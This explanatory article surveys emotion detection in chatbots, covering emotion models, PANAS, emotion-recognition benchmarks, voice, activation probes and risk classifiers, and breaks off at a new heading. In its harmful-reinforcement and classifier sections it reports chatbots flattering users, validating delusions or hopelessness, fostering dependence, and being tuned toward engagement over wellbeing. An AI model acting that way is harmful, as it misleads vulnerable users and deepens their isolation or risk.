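# Emotional-state detection in conversational AI and the trade-off between user wellbeing and engagement

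## What is being detected, and what the trade-off is

Emotional-state detection in conversational AI means estimating how a person feels from what they type or say to a chatbot. In some systems a separate program scores each message, and in others the language model behind the chatbot detects emotional cues while composing a reply. Developers use these estimates to find users in crisis, adjust the tone and content of replies, and direct people to help outside the conversation. They can also use the same estimates to please users or keep them talking, and companies make money when people use their chatbots.

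The phrase "how a person feels" can cover many things, as an invented conversation shows. A man asks a chatbot to help him answer his manager, who criticised him in front of colleagues. He says he is furious. Once the email is finished, he mentions that he has slept badly for a month and no longer enjoys anything he used to. When the chatbot asks about friends, he says he stopped returning their calls in the spring because talking to the chatbot every night is easier. He then writes that his sister will be fine once the insurance pays out, which may be a sign that he is considering suicide.

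His fury is an emotion in the narrow sense because it is brief and about something. The Paul Ekman Group, founded by the psychologist, says emotions last seconds to minutes and moods can last for hours. By that standard the month of flatness is a mood. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites the 1980 edition of the American psychiatric diagnostic manual, which compared emotions to weather and moods to climate, but adds that researchers have never agreed on the criteria. *Distinctions between emotion and mood*, by Beedie, Terry and Lane, found that 65% of 106 non-academic respondents distinguished the two by cause and 40% by duration, whereas academic authors cited duration most often. For a chatbot, duration matters more in practice. A single message can be good evidence of an emotion, but a mood shows only across many messages or days, so the system has to keep some record of earlier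 messages. One proposal in the encyclopedia treats mood as a running average of shorter emotional episodes, which a program could compute directly.

The remark about the insurance contains no emotion word, so software that only labelled feelings might score it as neutral. It matters because it hints at suicidal intent, which is a clinical risk. Psychosis (a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions) and mania (a period of abnormally high energy, with little sleep and racing or grandiose thoughts) are also clinical risks. Unpleasant feelings are a poor guide to any of the three, since a person in a manic episode may feel wonderful and a person with a suicide plan may write calmly. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes both implicit and explicit signs in its estimate of how many messages point to suicidal thoughts or intent.

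The nightly visits and unanswered calls suggest emotional reliance, meaning attachment to a chatbot at the expense of relationships, obligations or wellbeing. Heavy use alone does not meet this definition. Detecting emotional reliance also requires evidence about the user's life offline, which the chatbot has only if the user mentions it.

### Categories and dimensions

Emotion recognition in conversation is the task of labelling the emotion in each turn of a dialogue, using the turns before it. *Affective Computing in Serious Games for Physical Rehabilitation*, a 2026 survey, names two dominant models for such labels: a list of separate emotions and a small set of continuous scales.

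*An Argument for Basic Emotions* (Ekman, 1992) is the best-known case for sorting emotions into a list. Ekman had once thought that a scale from pleasant to unpleasant was enough to tell emotions apart, but he abandoned this idea after finding facial expressions that appeared to be universal. The paper discusses anger, fear, sadness, enjoyment, disgust and surprise, and proposes nine characteristics of such emotions, including quick onset, brief duration and a distinctive signal. Ekman treats each emotion as a family of related states and does not regard the borders between families as fuzzy. The anger family is large, and he and a colleague had described more than 60 anger expressions. His strongest evidence comes from faces, which a text-only chatbot cannot see, so using the same list for typed messages assumes that words fall into the same categories as facial expressions.

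*A Circumplex Model of Affect* (Russell, 1980) places feelings on a circle. The horizontal axis is valence, how pleasant the state is, and the vertical axis is arousal, how activated the person is. Pleasure lies at 0 degrees, excitement at 45, arousal at 90, distress at 135 and displeasure at 180, with depression, sleepiness and relaxation completing the circle. When Russell asked 36 students to arrange the eight terms in a ring, ten produced exactly the predicted order, and the median correlation with the prediction was 0.80. The students also sorted 28 emotion words into the eight categories. The words overlapped neighbouring categories, which Russell took as evidence that emotion terms have no sharp boundaries.

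Scales handle mixed and mild states well, and they allow for degrees of error, so mistaking "nervous" for "jittery" is a near miss. But "angry" and "afraid" lie close together on Russell's circle because both are unpleasant and activated, even though a frightened user and an angry one usually need different replies.

The choice affects how well a system scores. In *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), eleven adults held 200 conversations with chatbots and could tag any turn with an emotion word. Eleven language models then tried to predict the tags. When only the exact word counted, ten of the models scored between 0.13 and 0.14 on F1, which penalizes both missed and wrong labels and has a maximum of 1. When words with similar valence and arousal earned partial credit, all eleven models scored between 0.23 and 0.28.

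### PANAS, the usual questionnaire

To check an estimate, researchers need something to compare it with, and most often they ask the person. The emotion words in AttuneBench come from the standard instrument for this, the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), which Watson, Clark and Tellegen introduced in *Development and Validation of Brief Measures of Positive and Negative Affect* (1988). It has 20 words, ten on a positive scale (interested, excited, enthusiastic, proud and others) and ten on a negative scale (distressed, guilty, scared, hostile and others). The respondent rates each word from 1 to 5, so each scale runs from 10 to 50. Researchers can ask about any of seven time frames, including the present moment, today, the past year and life in general, so the same words can record either a passing state or a lasting disposition. Students rating the present moment averaged 29.7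 on the positive scale and 14.8 on the negative.

The questionnaire is reliable in that the items within each scale agree with one another (coefficients of 0.84 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect). The two scales are nearly independent, with correlations between −0.12 and −0.23. Watson and colleagues also found that scores on the negative scale correlated strongly with a 58-item checklist of psychological distress (0.74 for ratings of the past few weeks).

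Its scale names mislead many of the people who use it. "Positive affect" here means activated pleasure, typified by excitement, and the 20 words do not include happy, calm, sad or lonely. LaRowe, Connell Bohlen and Williams (2024), in *There is no happiness in positive affect*, reviewed 140 psychology articles and found that over half of those using the underlying model had misread it as covering all pleasant and unpleasant feeling. On Russell's circle, sadness lies 45 degrees from the high end of the negative scale and 45 degrees from the low end of the positive one. If the circle held exactly, sadness would raise the negative score and lower the positive one, each at about 70% strength (the cosine of 45 degrees). The man in the example would probably give low ratings to "interested" and "enthusiastic", so a researcher who looked only at the negative scale could underestimate how bad he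 feels.

### Harmful reinforcement

A system can correctly detect a user's emotional state and still reply in a way that makes the user worse off. Harmful reinforcement means replies that strengthen a user's delusions, hopelessness, intent to self-harm or unhealthy dependence.

In OpenAI's example of delusion, a user believes that aircraft overhead are stealing and inserting thoughts. Asking which aircraft began it would reinforce the delusion. OpenAI wants the chatbot to acknowledge the fear and state plainly that no aircraft can do this. A reply that reinforces hopelessness can sound sympathetic, as when a user who has had forty job applications rejected writes that there is no point in looking any more, and the chatbot agrees that giving up is realistic. Dependence grows when a chatbot tells a user who prefers it to real people that it does understand them better than their friends. In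 OpenAI's sample reply to such a user, the chatbot says it is there to add to what people give, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier.

Good replies treat a user's feelings separately from the user's beliefs. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, quoted in *AI craziness mitigation efforts*, describes the aim as "acknowledging feelings without reinforcing harmful or ungrounded beliefs". This is hard because people often state both in one sentence. A related fault is sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true or good for them. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) warns that tailoring a chatbot's tone to the individual can create false intimacy or reinforce an existing worldview. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that warmth and sycophancy come from different behaviours, which the company can train and test independently.

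### Engagement and wellbeing

Engagement is how much and how often people use a product. Companies measure it from their own logs, using minutes per session, messages sent, days between visits, and retention (the share of new users still active after a set period, such as a month). The figures cover every user and cost almost nothing to collect.

Wellbeing is how well a person's life is going for them, and measuring it requires asking them. Lubrano and colleagues gave their participants the WHO-5, five statements about good spirits, calm, energy, rest and interest over the past two weeks, along with four-question scales for depression and for anxiety. Other questionnaires cover loneliness or daily functioning. People skip such surveys, and a change in the answers may have nothing to do with the chatbot, so researchers need a comparison group to tell whether the product caused it. A developer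 therefore has daily data on engagement but, at best, occasional data on wellbeing. A thumbs-up on a reply records the user's approval and doesn't measure engagement or wellbeing.

### Classifiers and reward models

Most systems that look for risk use a classifier, a model that sorts a message or conversation into categories such as "possible suicidal intent" or "none". It typically gives each case a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which a case is flagged. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that the classifier flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision.

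Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of users or messages in which the condition is present before any test. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the share of unaffected cases that the classifier wrongly flags, then

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

Suppose that 100 conversations in a million involve the condition, and that the classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags 90 real cases and 9,999 others, so its precision is about 0.9%. With the same error rates and one real case in every 100 conversations, precision would be about 48%. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and it accepts some false alarms to achieve useful recall.

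Classifiers find cases, while training on human feedback shapes much of how the chatbot replies. People compare two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. A reward model learns from many such choices to predict which replies people prefer. It gives each reply a score, and in the usual formulation the predicted odds that a person will choose one reply over another depend only on the difference between their scores. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. The scores are based on raters' opinions when they read the replies, and do not reflect how users were doing a month later unless the developer collects and adds that information.

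### From signal to next model

These parts form a chain of five steps. In the example, the *signal* is what the man writes, together with anything the system has kept from earlier nights. The *inference* is the estimate drawn from it, that he is angry, has been low for weeks, is dependent and is possibly suicidal. The *response* is what the product does next, which might be a direct question about suicide, a helpline number, a gentler tone or nothing at all. The *effect on the user* follows over minutes and months. The *feedback* then shapes the next model, and it can consist of user ratings, usage figures, or the judgement of clinicians, whom OpenAI has asked to write ideal replies and rate actual ones.

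Lubrano and colleagues found that a model's rank at recognising emotion was only weakly related to its rank at predicting which reply the person would prefer, or to the judged quality of its own replies.

Wellbeing and engagement can conflict when the chatbot responds, and again when feedback is used to train it. Suppose the chatbot asks the man directly whether he is thinking of suicide and urges him to ring his sister. He rings her, and the conversation ends. The reply did badly on minutes of use that evening, so a developer who trained on that measure would make such replies rarer. But it may increase engagement over a year, if he recovers, trusts the product and keeps his subscription. A long conversation may also be what helps him, on a night when nobody else is awake.

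The Decoder, a technology news site, sees a dilemma for OpenAI because users' emotional attachment to a product can drive engagement but also be risky for people in crisis. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an account of the document that sets out how its models should behave, says the company intends to optimise replies for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The wording allows that some time on site benefits users, but usage logs alone are not enough to identify which time does.

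## Inferring emotion from words, voice and a model's internal activations

A system has to infer a user's feelings before it can act on them, whether to help the user or to prolong the session. Most chatbots receive only typed words. Some also receive speech, and a developer with access to the language model can examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a conversation.

### From word lists to whole dialogues

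The oldest method for detecting emotion in text looks up each word's emotional scores in a list and averages them across the message. "Furious", for example, might have a low valence and a high arousal. Such lists remain useful for narrow tasks. Lubrano and colleagues used one in AttuneBench to award partial credit based on how close two emotion words are in meaning. But detecting emotion this way ignores word order and everything the user wrote earlier, so "I'm not angry" is scored as an angry message.

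*Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the field from hand-designed features, through neural networks that learn their own, to large language models. Early networks did poorly on dialogue. The best network in *Emotion Detection on TV Show Transcripts with Sequence-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zahiri and Choi, 2017) assigned the correct one of seven emotion labels to 37.9% of lines from the sitcom *Friends*.

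Later researchers gave the networks more of the conversation. A recurrent network processes the turns in order and keeps a running summary of each speaker's state. A graph network treats each turn as a point and links it to related turns, so a remark can affect how the network classifies the reply. Both need thousands of labelled turns for training and can output only the labels they trained on. A large language model can do without this training. A developer puts the whole dialogue in a prompt, lists the permitted labels and asks for one.

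Suppose the man in the earlier example, once his email is done, writes "I'm not even angry any more." *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues, 2026) tests models on turns like this one. The prompt contains all the preceding turns, each with its speaker's name, and the model outputs one label. The usual labels are anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral. If the model answers "sadness" and the official label is "neutral", the answer counts as a false alarm for sadness and a miss for neutral.

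More conversational context improves emotion recognition only up to a point. *Causal Emotion Recognition in Conversation* (2026) reports that extra turns stopped improving results after 10 to 30 on IEMOCAP, a collection of long two-person dialogues. On MELD, a collection of *Friends* scenes averaging under ten turns, the benefit levelled off immediately. Neither collection could show whether a record of conversations over many evenings helps a system notice a month of low mood.

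### How researchers score the labels

For each emotion, researchers combine precision P and recall R into a single figure, F1, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose annotators marked 80 turns as sad, and a model labels 40 turns as sad and gets 20 of them right. Its precision is 0.5 (20 of 40), its recall is 0.25 (20 of 80), and its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.33. F1 stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model cannot score well by labelling everything sad or by labelling only the most obvious case.

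There are two common ways to average over emotions. If there are K emotions, and nₖ of the N turns carry emotion k, then

macro F1 = (1/K) Σ F1ₖ

weighted F1 = Σ (nₖ/N) F1ₖ

Macro F1 counts every emotion equally, while weighted F1 counts common emotions more. The choice matters because most turns in some benchmarks are neutral. In DailyDialog, a benchmark of everyday exchanges, 83% of turns are neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would get a weighted F1 of about 0.76 and a macro F1 of about 0.13. The four language models that Ben Khalifa and colleagues tested on DailyDialog scored 0.32 to 0.41 on macro F1. Their weighted scores were 0.63 to 0.77, so they look little or no better than that program when judged by weighted F1 alone.

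Systems that combine words with other signals show the same gap. *CLEAR* (2026) reports a weighted F1 of 70.07% on MELD and a macro F1 of 57.46%. In *A Mixture-of-Experts Model for Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026), the F1 on MELD is 81.3% for neutral turns and 30.6% for fearful ones. MELD's test set has only 50 fearful turns, so the F1 for fear is imprecise and barely affects the weighted average. A chatbot meant to notice distress needs to do well on fear and sadness, so macro F1 is the better guide.

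Wording can also distort scores. One of the four language models, Qwen-32B, scored zero for "joy" on MELD but 0.56 for "happiness" on DailyDialog. It seems more likely that the model answered with a different word from the one expected than that it couldn't recognise joy in MELD's sitcom dialogue.

### When people disagree about the label

Ben Khalifa and colleagues wanted to know how many of the models' errors are really errors. They drew 200 utterances from each of four benchmarks and had four new annotators choose one label for each utterance from that benchmark's own list. The original label counted as a fifth opinion. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, averaged over all pairs of annotators:

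κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two people agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

| Benchmark | Material | Labels | Neutral share | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELD | Scenes from *Friends* | 7 | 48% | 0.43 |
| DailyDialog | Everyday exchanges between two people | 7 | 83% | 0.29 |
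| IEMOCAP | Scripted and improvised dialogues | 6 | 23% | 0.27 |
| EmoryNLP | Scenes from *Friends* | 7, including "peaceful" and "powerful" | 30% | 0.14 |

At least four of the five opinions matched in only 35% of cases. Those utterances were mostly neutral, while the annotators usually disagreed about fear, disgust and sadness.

Two of the kappas may not be new measurements. *Style Amnesia* (2025) reports the same values to two decimal places, 0.43 for MELD and 0.27 for IEMOCAP, as the agreement among the original annotators, although it names a different version of kappa. The conclusion doesn't depend on these two figures, since the original annotators disagreed just as much. *MELD* (2018), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports a kappa of 0.34, with five crowd workers labelling each utterance. A majority vote then picked the final label, which hides the disagreement from anyone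 who later uses the data.

The models misclassified some kinds of utterance more often than others. Ben Khalifa and colleagues read 300 misclassified utterances, then used a simple program to search the full test sets for the patterns they noticed. On DailyDialog, the models' labels differed from the official ones in roughly 45% to 50% of utterances with a negation or an exclamation mark. The models made fewer errors on very short replies.

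The man's message shows why a "wrong" label can be a reasonable reading. "I'm not even angry any more" names an emotion and denies it. He may have calmed down, which would make the message neutral. He may have given up, which is closer to sadness, or he may still be angry and unwilling to say so. An exclamation mark is also ambiguous, because it shows that a feeling is strong but not which feeling it is. When only one label counts as correct, every other reasonable reading is scored as a mistake. The makeup of DailyDialog may also explain some of the pattern. Most of its turns are neutral, and exclamation marks probably cluster in the emotional ones, which are harder to label with or without punctuation.

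Annotators tended to disagree when the speaker's intention was unclear, when the speaker seemed to want several things at once, or when the utterance contained no emotion word. A small model that used such cues predicted the level of agreement with 58% to 84% accuracy, depending on the benchmark. The team coded the cues for only 100 utterances per benchmark and tested the model on a quarter of them, so each accuracy figure is based on about 25 utterances.

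The team also rescored eight language models, accepting any label that at least one of the five people chose. Accuracy rose to between 70% and 97%, but this scoring is too lenient to show how far ambiguity explains the errors. If the five people spread their choices over three of the seven labels, any of those three counts as correct, and "neutral" is often among them. When the models agreed with one another, 76% to 86% of their shared answers were neutral or positive, and they still missed fear and disgust. Ambiguity explains some of the errors, but the models also tend to choose common labels.

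Ben Khalifa and colleagues propose asking a language model whether each emotion is plausible, one at a time. Six models asked this way agreed with the human annotators with kappas from 0.32 to 0.67. This format suits a chatbot better than a forced choice among seven words, because the system only needs to know that sadness is plausible to decide whether to ask a user how they are coping.

### When users label their own feelings

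The labels discussed so far come from observers, but in AttuneBench the participants labelled their own feelings. The models rarely matched the exact words participants chose, and the differences between models on this measure were too small to distinguish reliably from chance.

The PANAS list includes near-synonyms such as "scared" and "afraid", and exact scoring gives a model no credit for answering one when the participant chose the other. The list has no word for sadness or happiness, so participants had to record these common feelings under other words, and the model had to predict which ones. Tagging was also optional, so a model may lose points for naming a feeling that the participant had but did not record.

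A small pilot suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the task itself. Three people read seven of the conversations and tried to predict the participants' tags. They scored between 0.168 and 0.192, which is very low but still higher than any model's average over all 200 conversations. On average, any two readers' tags overlapped by only about 22%. Self-reports are also an imperfect standard. One of the readers had been the participant in one of the seven conversations, and weeks later they rated how well the chatbot's replies fitted differently than they had the first time.

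The 200 conversations came from only 11 participants, all native English speakers in the United States, and three of them produced 128 of the conversations. The small sample matters most for the study's most worrying result, that the models did worse on participants with a mental health diagnosis. With partial credit for similar words, the models averaged 0.202 for those participants and 0.310 for the others, and the gap appeared in all 11 models. If the gap holds more widely, detection is worst for the users who may need it most. But the comparison is between six people and five, and one or two participants with unusual tagging habits could account for much of the gap.

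Recognising a feeling is only weakly linked to knowing which reply the person wants. A man who is furious with his manager, for example, may want sympathy, or he may just want an email written. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same exact emotion F1 (0.140 and 0.138), but Opus correctly predicted which of two replies the participant preferred 64.6% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 47.0%, slightly worse than chance. Across all 2,200 model-conversation pairs, the correlation between the two skills was 0.03. Noise must be part of the reason, since exact F1 is too crude a score to correlate strongly with anything. The gap between Opus and GPT-5.4 still shows that two models can label feelings equally well and differ widely in judging what a user wants.

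### What the voice adds

Speech carries information that a transcript leaves out, such as pitch, loudness, pace and pauses, which vary with arousal. People tend to speak higher, louder and faster when they are angry, frightened or elated, and lower, slower and more quietly when they are sad. These cues are less useful for telling pleasant states from unpleasant ones, because rage and delight can both raise the voice, so identifying the valence often depends on the words. The voice helps most when the words reveal little or mislead, as when someone says "I'm fine" in a flat tone after a long pause.

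Older systems measured features such as pitch directly. Current ones pass the recording through an encoder, a network that turns successive slices of sound into lists of numbers. An adapter then converts these lists into a form that a language model can process together with the text, as Wu and colleagues describe. The encoder learns which information to keep during training, without being programmed to measure specific features such as pauses. This makes it hard to find out which cue produced a given answer.

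How much the voice contributes depends on the material. *From Generative to Discriminative* (2026) compares speech models with a text-only language model. On IEMOCAP, the text model had a macro F1 of 54.16%, against 76.69% for the best speech model. On MELD, the text model did better, with 47.32% against 43.33%. MELD's lines come from a sitcom, whose writers put the emotion into the words, whereas many lines in IEMOCAP could be spoken in several moods. The comparison is rough because the models differ in more than their access to sound.

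Emotion is harder to detect in natural speech. A 2025 research challenge used podcast recordings and eight emotion labels, and the organisers' baseline reached a macro F1 of 32.93%. *ABHINAYA* (2025) describes a system whose final version combined speech with transcripts and scored 44.02%. The team's best speech-only model scored 35.34% on the same test, so the transcripts helped considerably.

These scores probably overstate how well the systems would perform in deployment, where they cannot skip ambiguous cases. According to *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025), at least five annotators labelled each clip, and the organisers left clips without an agreed emotion out of the test set. *MEDUSA* (2025) trains on about 20,000 such clips by replacing the single label with each emotion's share of the votes. If three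 annotators hear anger and two hear sadness, the model learns to output 60% anger and 40% sadness.

Older results deserve particular caution. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) cites a finding that 80.77% of papers in the field report results on the IEMOCAP dataset that others cannot reproduce. This is mainly because the dataset has no standard training and test split, so each team chose its own.

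### Whether expression reveals feeling

Even perfect agreement among annotators would show only that they read an expression the same way. The best-known challenge to inferring feeling from expression is Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues' review of research on faces. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019) concluded that the link is too loose to support confident inference. People often feel angry without scowling, they scowl for other reasons, such as concentration, and they express emotion differently across cultures and situations. The review is about faces, but the same doubts apply to a raised voice or an exclamation mark.

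Defenders of emotion recognition have two main replies. *Mapping the Passions* (Cowen, Sauter and colleagues, 2019) argues that the disappointing results come partly from looking for six emotions in stereotyped faces, and that the link between expression and emotion is stronger when researchers allow for many more emotions, for blends, and for the voice as well as the face. The second reply is that a cue that accompanies a feeling only some of the time can still raise the estimated probability of that feeling, and a system can combine many weak cues with the content of the conversation. This justifies an estimate with a realistic margin of error, but not telling a user what they feel.

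Tanaka, Uehara and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Transcription in Conversation*, collected 1,002 Japanese text dialogues from 199 crowd workers. In each one, a speaker told a listener about a personal experience, and after every turn the person who had just written described their own emotional state in free text. This allows a direct comparison between what people wrote to each other and what they said they felt.

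In one dialogue, a speaker describes nearly hitting a cyclist who had no lights. The listener sympathises, and the speaker replies that their heart almost stopped and that anger came afterwards. Asked how they felt at that point in the conversation, the speaker reported being happy that the listener had understood. GPT-4.1 correctly identified the fear, relief and anger in the story but missed the happiness the speaker reported. A Llama model that the team had trained on similar self-descriptions identified the happiness.

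The team scored the models by splitting each description into single statements and having another language model check which ones matched. With no examples in its prompt, GPT-4.1 covered 42.3% of what people had reported, but only 14.7% of its statements matched a report. The trained Llama model wrote less. It covered 19.7% of what people had reported, and 28.5% of its statements matched. The setting exaggerates the gap between expression and feeling because the team instructed speakers to recount past emotions. A person in a crisis is more likely to write about what they feel now. But people often tell a chatbot about something that happened last week, and a system that labels the emotion in the story will misread how they feel while telling it.

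The self-descriptions may also help explain the annotator disagreement described earlier. Three people who labelled the descriptions reached a kappa of 0.533, higher than in any of the four older benchmarks, and only about 5.6% of the emotional descriptions carried more than one label. The comparison is loose because the datasets differ in language and method, but the results fit the idea that annotators disagree about utterances mainly because the utterance leaves out what the speaker felt, and less because speakers feel several things at once.

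### Reading a model's activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a vector, a long list of numbers that reflects the token and the text before it. A probe is a simple classifier that uses one of these vectors to predict something about the text, such as whether the user is distressed. Since the chatbot computes the vectors anyway, a developer can run a probe on every turn with little extra computation. Outsiders can run probes only on models whose weights are public.

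Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026), in *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*, trained linear probes for distress on two such models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Their procedure is typical:

1. They took conversations from two sources, a set of emotional-support dialogues and a collection of real ChatGPT logs, and cut each into growing prefixes. A prefix is the conversation up to a certain point, such as the first turn or the first two.
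2. Another language model, the teacher, labelled the user's distress in each prefix as none, mild, or moderate and above.
3. They ran each prefix through the model under study, without changing that model, and saved the vector h of the last token at every layer.
4. For each layer, they fitted a weight vector wₖ and a constant bₖ for each distress level k. The probe's probability for level k is exp(wₖ·h + bₖ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all three levels. Training adjusts the weights until the teacher's labels receive high probability.
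5. They tested the probes on prefixes held back from training, kept the three best layers, and averaged their probabilities.

The probes for Llama reached a macro F1 of about 0.76, and those for OLMo about 0.70. "None" was easy to identify (0.93) and "mild" was the hardest (0.61). The probes are linear, meaning they only add up weighted numbers, so if they work, the information must already be present in the vector in a simple form. A more powerful probe might compute the answer itself from cruder traces of the words.

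Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, used a more powerful probe, a small two-layer network, on models from the Qwen and Llama families. They assembled about 400,000 short texts in seven categories. Some were ordinary Reddit comments, some were neutral comments that a language model had rewritten to express an emotion, and some were written entirely by a language model. The probes did no better than chance on the input to the first layer, before the model had combined information from different words. Accuracy then rose quickly through the layers and peaked before the last one, at 77.6% halfway through a three-billion-parameter Llama model and 79.8% three quarters of the way through a four-billion-parameter Qwen model.

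Asking the smallest Qwen model for the emotion gave 51.0% accuracy, while a probe on its final layer gave 71.7%. For the largest Qwen model tested, with eight billion parameters, the figures were 78.7% and 80.6%. Small models therefore contain information about emotion that is missing from their answers, but the advantage of probing had almost disappeared at eight billion parameters, well below the size of today's leading chatbots.

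Zhang and Zhong tested how long the information lasts by having the models write replies and training a probe to recover the user's original emotion from the vectors of the reply. The emotion remained detectable for hundreds of tokens. Anger and fear lasted longest, while joy and surprise faded quickly. The probe may be picking up the tone of the reply, since a soothing reply to an angry user is evidence that the user was angry. The result therefore doesn't prove that the model keeps a separate record of the user's mood.

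### Support strategies at different levels of distress

Star and colleagues used their probes to test whether a model's replies change with the distress it appears to register. They split 472 Reddit posts from people seeking support into fragments and sent the fragments to the model one at a time, as if a user were gradually telling the story. Another language model then coded each reply for the kinds of support it contained.

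As users' estimated distress rose from none to moderate or above, the share of Llama's replies that taught facts or skills fell from 35.8% to 8.3%, while the share that validated the user's view or conduct rose from 28.4% to 59.4%. Llama also expressed empathy and referred users to outside help more often. OLMo also taught less at higher distress, but its validation rate stayed between about 60% and 67%, and it gave less advice.

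The decline in teaching is the most robust result because it appeared in both models. The language model that coded the replies agreed moderately with each of two human coders about which ones contained teaching (kappas of 0.48 and 0.53), although the two people agreed less with each other (0.29). The result for validation is less certain because the same two people barely agreed on which replies contained it (a kappa of 0.16), and the models were instructed to validate the user's feelings. The baseline for every comparison is also uncertain because few turns were labeled "none".

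The pattern does not show that the models used the information the probes found. A distressed message contains words that invite comfort, and those words could affect both the probe's estimate and the reply. To test whether the models use this information, researchers would have to change the relevant part of the activations while keeping the message the same, and see whether the reply changed. Star and colleagues only recorded the activations, and describe their findings as correlations.

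### Whose judgement a probe recovers

A probe learns to reproduce its training labels, and in both studies the labels came from a language model. High accuracy therefore means that the probe agrees with the labelling model. It shows that the user felt that way only to the extent that the labelling model was right. (Classifiers for clinical risk inherit the judgement of their labellers in the same way.)

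Zhang and Zhong used Qwen3-32B to label their texts, and in one of the examples they print, it labelled the message "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!" as sadness. A probe that correctly called this message joyful would have been marked wrong. One mistake is weak evidence about the labels on 400,000 texts, but the accuracy figures can't show how common such mistakes are, because they treat the labels as correct. Zhang and Zhong acknowledge that the figures may also favour the Qwen models, which come from the same family as the labeller.

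Star and colleagues compared their probes with human ratings of the distress in each Reddit post. The probe's estimate matched the human rating for 56.8% of turns, with a weighted kappa of only 0.277. The probe mostly erred by overestimating distress. Among turns from posts that people had rated as showing no distress, it detected none in 17.6%, mild distress in 55.4%, and moderate or greater distress in 27%. The comparison is imperfect because people rated whole posts, while the probe rated a conversation in progress. Even so, a developer who used this probe to trigger supportive messages would send many of them to people who did not seem distressed to human readers.

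Star and colleagues reply that agreement with people is the wrong test. They want to know what the model itself represents as distress, because that is what could affect its behaviour. This aim is reasonable, but the training labels don't fully serve it. The labels come from a teacher model, so a successful probe shows that the activations contain enough information to reproduce the teacher's labels. The model under study may encode that information without representing distress in the same cases.

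A direct test would use conversations in which users report their own feelings turn by turn, as in AttuneBench or the Japanese dialogues. Researchers would train one probe on the users' reports and another on a language model's labels, then test both on new users in cases where the report and the label disagree. If the first probe predicted the reports in those cases, the activations would contain information about the user's feelings that the labelling model had missed. If it could not, probing would offer a way to get a language model's labels with less computation. Neither team collected such reports, so their results don't show which is the case.

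## Detecting crisis, delusion and emotional reliance across millions of users

A company with hundreds of millions of users cannot act on every sad message, and emotion labels, as the insurance remark showed, are a poor guide to danger. Current systems therefore classify risk. Specialists write a taxonomy, a guide that defines each kind of risk and gives examples. Clinicians or other trained people use it to label sample conversations. Developers then train or instruct a classifier to reproduce those labels on live conversations, and they set the threshold for flagging one. The classifier flags the man's remark only if the taxonomy covers indirect signs of suicidal intent, the labellers recognised similar remarks, and the threshold is low enough to catch a sentence that could also be innocent.

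Such monitoring is recent. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, some users were already having disturbing conversations while OpenAI was searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

### Counting affective cues

EmoClassifiersV1, the best-documented set of classifiers, detects affective cues, which are points in a conversation where emotion shapes the exchange. These cues are milder than signs of risk. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the set's 25 classifiers, which OpenAI built for a joint study with the MIT Media Lab. Each is a written question that a language model answers with yes, no or unsure.

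Five top-level classifiers check a whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and possible dependence. Twenty narrower ones detect specific cues, and each runs only if a related top-level classifier gives a positive result. This saves much computation because most conversations have little emotional content. Twelve of the twenty check the user's messages for cues such as distress when the chatbot is unavailable, fear of addiction, or a preference for the chatbot over people. The sample phrase for that last cue is "It's easier to talk to you than to my friends", which is close to what the man in the example says. Six check the chatbot's messages for cues such as pet names, claims to be sentient, or stated wishes for the user to keep talking. The remaining two check an exchange between user and chatbot.

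In the standard version, a conversation counts as positive if any one message triggers the classifier, so errors build up with length. If a classifier wrongly fired on 1% of messages, it would mislabel about 10% of ten-message conversations and 63% of hundred-message ones. Phang and colleagues tested a correction. If m of a conversation's N messages triggered the classifier, and an ordinary conversation has K messages, the adjusted score is

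1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. The result is the probability that K messages drawn at random would include at least one that triggered the classifier. One trigger in 100 messages scores 0.1 if K is 10. The correction lowered the scores of the heaviest users somewhat but left the overall pattern intact. For the main analysis of over three million ChatGPT conversations, the team avoided the message-by-message tally by submitting each conversation whole. These were voice conversations, but the classifiers read only the transcripts.

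There is little evidence that the classifiers are accurate. The team checked each one against a small set of internal examples and presents the results as descriptive statistics, without claiming high precision for individual conversations. The team also compared the classifiers' results with survey answers from about 400 heavy users. Those who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend tended to trigger the classifiers more often. This supports using the classifiers to compare groups of users, but a flag on one person's conversation could easily be wrong. A later version has 53 classifiers, each with its own validation set, and some with alternative wordings of the question.

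### Where each company draws the line

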